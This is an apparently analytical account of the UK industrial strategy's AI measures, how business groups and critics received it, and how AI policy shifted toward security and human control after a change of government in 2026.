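The sector plan's five AI measures do not include a safety programme. The closest commitment is in a section on technology adoption, where the UK government promised to support AI assurance, the industry that checks whether AI systems are reliable and meet legal or technical standards. The government planned a skills framework for assurance workers and an innovation fund, and hoped that the industry would produce £6.5 billion of gross value added by 2035, more than the whole AI sector produced in 2023.

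Ministers mainly valued assurance as a way to increase trust and therefore adoption. Assurance can also make AI safer, for example if an independent tester finds that a medical system fails for certain patients. By June 2026 the government had published an assurance roadmap, established the fund and opened a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. It did not report how many systems had been tested as a result.

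The plan's chapter on regulation is mostly about helping companies bring products to market. The government promised to cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25%, asked regulators to report on how they promote AI innovation, and wanted them to take "more proportionate risks". It also supported supervised trials, including one for AI medical devices. Ministers have since proposed a law that would let them temporarily change regulations so that companies can test AI products. Such trials can reveal problems before wide release, but they depend on relaxing existing rules.

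The AI Security Institute works on the risks of the most capable models, outside the sector plan. DSIT described the institute's Inspect software, which researchers use to test AI models, separately from the plan in its annual report for 2025–26. But in the cyber security chapter of the June 2026 update, ministers mention the institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, referring to the institute by its former name.

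## How the strategy was received, and what happened after Reeves left office

Business groups welcomed the strategy in June 2025 and still supported it a year later. They objected mainly to how ministers carried it out, and above all to the price of electricity.

### Whether eight sectors amount to a choice

Critics of the green paper had complained that its eight sectors covered almost all of the economy. The CBI thought the final strategy had dealt with this, because ministers had picked out a few subsectors within each sector, such as pharmaceuticals and film production.

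It also wanted to add airports, logistics and agriculture, since firms outside the list might miss out on targeted help, especially with skills. There is a case for each addition, such as farming's importance to food security, but a body with members in most industries has little reason to ask for a shorter list. Ministers had already promised some help to "foundational" industries such as steel, chemicals and ports, so support was never strictly limited to the eight sectors.

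Lobbying also helped shape the list of six frontier technologies. The technology trade body techUK noted in *tech2035* that it had asked ministers to keep five existing priorities and add cyber security, which they did.

### How much of the money was new

The CBI calculated that the £86 billion for research and development was only a slight increase after inflation. This was far less than it had asked for, though it called the settlement significant given the state of the public finances. It welcomed the £2 billion for AI but noted that ministers would spread it across computing, support for growing companies and skills. It could not tell how much of the extra £1.2 billion a year for skills was new money.

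Academics had similar doubts about other parts of the plan. *Foundations First* (Rattle and Taylor, 2025) was broadly positive about the plan's measures to cut industrial emissions but questioned the funding and timetable.

A year later, Make UK said more bluntly that the headline £4.3 billion for manufacturing consisted largely of repackaged earlier commitments, and that the British Business Bank had not yet invested most of its £4 billion for the eight sectors.

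Ministers replied in July 2026 in the UK Government's *Delivering the UK's Modern Industrial Strategy Year One*. They wrote that UK Research and Innovation had "pivoted" its programmes and would invest £9 billion in the strategy's sectors over the Spending Review period, half of it in innovative firms. This shows that money has moved towards the sectors, but redirecting spending does not increase it. The British Business Bank had also bought large stakes in two quantum computing companies for £40 million and £100 million, which together equal 3.5% of the £4 billion.

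### Energy and taxes

In June 2025 the CBI wrote that competitive energy prices and easier access to skilled workers mattered most to the strategy's success. The government's main response on energy prices, the scheme to cut manufacturers' electricity costs, does not start until 2027. Make UK argued that this was too late to affect investment decisions in 2026, when its members were paying over 60% more for electricity than their international competitors. The scheme also covers only about 10,000 of the country's 130,000 manufacturing firms.

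Technology companies complained instead that the scheme excludes data centres and telecoms networks. When techUK reviewed the digital and technologies plan after a year, it found a negative impact only in this area. In polling for the review, 37% of technology companies named energy costs as the greatest weakness of operating in Britain. Data centre operators reported that high electricity prices made data centres more expensive to run in Britain than in the United States, France or Sweden.

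In the year-one report, the government pointed out that it had cut network charges by 90% for the heaviest industrial users. It also plans to abolish Carbon Price Support, a tax on fossil fuels burned to generate electricity, in April 2028. Abolishing it could help data centres too, because it should lower the wholesale price of power for everyone.

Make UK aimed its complaint about taxes more directly at Reeves. It listed higher National Insurance, business rates and new employment rules among the costs that had led many manufacturers to use their capital to get by instead of investing it. Reeves had announced the rise in employers' National Insurance in her Budget of 30 October 2024, just over two weeks after she launched the green paper.

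The government defended its tax policy by citing the lowest headline corporation tax rate in the G7 and "full expensing", which lets companies immediately deduct the whole cost of new machinery from their taxable profits. These measures help profitable firms that invest, but do little for a firm with small profits and a large workforce, which pays National Insurance whether or not it makes money.

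### AI as an opportunity

The business groups mostly wanted the government to move faster on AI. The CBI had expected a more coherent plan for technology adoption and someone in government with the authority to run it. techUK asked what the AI adoption fund would pay for. It mentioned risk mainly when it welcomed work on standards and AI assurance, which it considered essential to "safe and effective adoption".

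By June 2026 techUK's main complaint about AI policy was that ministers had put off their decision on copyright while other countries moved ahead. Writers and musicians, who stood to lose from a decision in AI developers' favour, had more reason to welcome the delay.

techUK represents companies that sell AI, and many CBI members want to use it, so neither was likely to object that the strategy dwelt too much on opportunity. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that ministers had the balance right. A better indication is how the government's own treatment of AI changed over the following year.

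### Reeves's last year as Chancellor

Starmer reshuffled his cabinet in September 2025 and made Reynolds chief whip, the minister in charge of party discipline in the Commons. Kyle replaced Reynolds as Business Secretary, and Liz Kendall took over the technology department. Reynolds had signed the strategy's foreword with Starmer and Reeves, who both kept their jobs.

Kyle then defended the strategy in public. Drives & Controls' *Industrial Strategy ‘secures £250bn of investment and 45,000 jobs’* quoted him as saying of the first quarterly update that the strategy had "hit the ground running".

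Reeves concentrated on investment and the use of AI. She led a delegation to an investment conference in Saudi Arabia, which the government credited with £6.4 billion of trade and investment. In June 2026 she held an AI Adoption Summit, where the main announcement was a set of adoption plans for the strategy's sectors. According to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package*, an independent "AI Champion" wrote each of the six plans, and the one for clean energy was an interim version. The government published only an interim response.

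The summit touched on the worries about work that Reeves had raised in her Mais Lecture. techUK signed up to an Early Careers Jobs Alliance and to an agreement supporting the new AI Economics Institute. Both are small steps compared with the "profound disruption" she had warned of in the lecture.

### The first year's results

The government's main claim in the year-one report is that the strategy's sectors had attracted more than £380 billion of private commitments, supporting over 155,000 jobs. Officials reached these totals by adding up the announcements in four quarterly updates. About two thirds of the money was already in the first update.

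Some of the commitments also cover many years. Blackstone, an American investment firm, said in September 2025 that it would invest £100 billion in Britain over ten years. If officials counted that sum, Blackstone accounts for more than a quarter of the total. The total also does not show how much companies would have invested without the strategy.

Manufacturers had seen much less of this. In Make UK's survey, 55% reported no benefit from the strategy so far and 3% reported significant benefits. Both sets of figures can be right, because a few very large investments can produce a high total even when most firms see no benefit.

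techUK was more positive. In techUK's *The Industrial Strategy* (2026), it judged that the government had implemented 60% of the digital and technologies plan's commitments and part of another 35%. This measures whether ministers kept their promises, and a kept promise to publish a strategy counts as much as a kept promise to build a supercomputer. Make UK wanted ministers to report on results instead, such as private investment, productivity and the number of skilled jobs.

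### The advisory council

The green paper had promised a statutory council to hold ministers to a long-term plan. In June 2026 Make UK complained that the strategy still had no statutory footing and that the council had not yet shown a clear role. The Commons Business and Trade Committee had questioned the council that April (*Letter from the Chair of the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council*, 2026). In November the council still used the interim body's name and said its mandate came from the government, which suggests that Parliament had not established it in law.

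Even so, the first annual assessment of the strategy was fairly critical. The Industrial Strategy Advisory Council wrote in its *Annual Report 2026* (2026) that the strategy's diagnosis and priorities were still right, but that change was "not happening fast enough" on energy costs, skills, regulation, planning and access to finance. It wanted the second year to focus on execution.

The council's membership gives its assessment some weight. It includes company executives, two senior trade unionists, and Greg Clark, a former Conservative business secretary who published an industrial strategy in 2017. Critics had used research by another member, the economist Diane Coyle, to question the focus on favoured sectors. Members also advise ministers on the policy they are assessing, which gave them reason to be kind about its overall direction, so their criticism of the pace is more informative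 than their praise.

The council was still working out how to measure the strategy's success. It had commissioned the consultancy London Economics to set out how each part should lead to results, as a basis for later evaluation. Seventeen months after publication, neither ministers nor their advisers could say how much extra growth the strategy had produced.

### A new government

Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June 2026. Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, became Prime Minister on 20 July and appointed John Healey as Chancellor. On the same day, the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) recorded that Reeves had left the government. Young (2026) reported in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* that Kyle and Kendall had also left.

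Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for every AI measure in the digital and technologies plan. Science moved into an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. Within two days, members of the House of Lords were pressing the government on what would happen to its funding and plans for AI and science, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

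The strategy remained in place. By December Reynolds was Business Secretary again, and on 6 December he published jobs plans for two of the strategy's eight sectors, advanced manufacturing and the creative industries. In the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Thousands of new jobs for young people as reindustrialisation to drive opportunity* (2026), government and industry promised 45,000 apprenticeships a year from 2030, and Reynolds described the new policy of "reindustrialisation" as a pledge to deliver the industrial strategy.

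The two policies are not fully compatible, because Burnham wants Britain to make more things in more places, whereas about half of the strategy's sectors mainly sell services. Andy MacNae, a Labour MP who supports Burnham's policy, told the Commons in November that deindustrialisation resulted from a deliberate shift to a "city-centric, service sector-led" economy. Hansard's *Reindustrialisation* (2026) also records his view that technology "may enhance but will not replace" skilled manufacturing jobs.

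If that is right, AI becomes a reason to favour factories over offices. In the 2025 strategy, ministers had identified professional and business services as especially exposed to automation, but planned to help those firms adopt AI. MacNae offered no evidence that factory work is safer, and the strategy promised hubs to spread the use of robots.

Burnham also plans to give regions more say. Business Quarter's *Government shifts industrial policy towards regions* (2026) reported that the government would revive local industrial strategies and encourage each area to identify its own priority sectors. Reeves and Reynolds had also promised to back regional clusters, and 13 regions had published growth plans by July. But the national list of eight sectors will matter less as areas gain more freedom to choose their own. Burnham is also preparing a ten-year plan for the whole government, which could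 confirm or replace the industrial strategy's priorities.

### Healey's AI package

Healey announced a set of AI measures on 24 October 2026, a few days before the Budget. The largest items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) concern security:

| Measure | Funding |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including a £100 million laboratory | £165 million |
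| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra |
| Centre using AI to find weaknesses in critical computer systems | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, using AI agents for defence | £60 million |
| Sovereign AI fund | £60 million extra |
| Research on how AI will change jobs and industry | £10 million a year |

The first four total £415 million, about seven times the increase for the Sovereign AI fund. Healey also backed chip design in Edinburgh and an AI centre in Manchester, so the fund is only part of the spending on growth.

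The balance is very different from that of the 2025 strategy, which had no safety programme and did not mention the AI Security Institute. Healey and Reeves themselves differ less, since Reeves gave the institute £240 million in the Spending Review, twice what Healey added. But she kept that decision separate from the strategy's case for growth, while Healey presented the two together, with the Treasury arguing that Britain would gain economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand AI-enabled threats.

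Healey also spoke about jobs in a way the strategy had not, saying he shared "the concerns of working people" and wanted an approach that did not leave them behind. The £10 million a year funds research into the problem, not support for people who lose their jobs.

The new biosecurity laboratory, which will use AI to detect biological threats, shows how hard it is to avoid relying on foreign companies. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the public money going into the laboratory. In the same announcement, Narayan said that Britain could not afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

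Ministers' language about AI changed quickly that autumn. On 1 October, PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported Narayan's call for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Eleven days later, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) called public safety a "non-negotiable priority" and promised to legislate wherever necessary.

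On 30 November Burnham went further, warning that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could not be sure of controlling. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed an international agreement on keeping humans in control (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). He hopes to conclude the agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

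In 2025 ministers had covered such possibilities in a single sentence about "transformative AI" and had not discussed losing control. The change of government only partly explains this difference, because AI had also advanced a great deal. Burnham said the most capable models were improving much faster than anyone had expected. Reeves and her colleagues could not have known in June 2025 exactly what AI would be able to do by late 2026.

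### Kendall's criticism

Liz Kendall, who had been Technology Secretary for Reeves's last ten months as Chancellor, published *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026) on the day of Burnham's announcement. She argued that Britain would succeed with AI only if the government made it a top priority, and added that "this has not been the case so far." She wanted Burnham's ten-year plan and the next Spending Review to address AI throughout.

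Kendall supported the principle of human control and called for independent checks on companies' safety claims. She doubted that British law could do much on its own, because the most powerful models come from the United States and China. In her view, Britain would have more influence over safety if other countries depended on its technology, so supporting British AI companies was partly a safety policy. The argument is plausible for a company that supplies something the leading developers need, such as a specialised chip, but weaker for one that only uses their models.

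She also thought the government was spending far too little. American AI companies had raised $194 billion in venture capital in the previous year, more than six times the total for the EU and Britain combined. Healey had just found £6 billion for shipbuilding, a hundred times the £60 million he added to the Sovereign AI fund. Kendall asked what the fund could do with as much money as the British Business Bank, whose capacity of £25.6 billion is about 50 times the fund's original £500 million. She did not say where the money would come from or whether there were enough promising British companies to absorb it.

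Her verdict covers her own time in office as well as her successors', and she had an obvious interest in arguing that AI needed a stronger champion after Burnham closed her department. But she was well placed to know how much attention AI received in cabinet. Earlier in 2026, Reeves had also called AI one of her three big choices for the economy, which is hard to reconcile with this verdict.

Kendall proposed a named AI minister in every department, each with a plan for the technology's risks and benefits and a link to the Spending Review. Burnham's new committee, which he chairs, meets part of that demand by bringing ministers together. It does not give AI a larger budget, which Kendall considered just as important.
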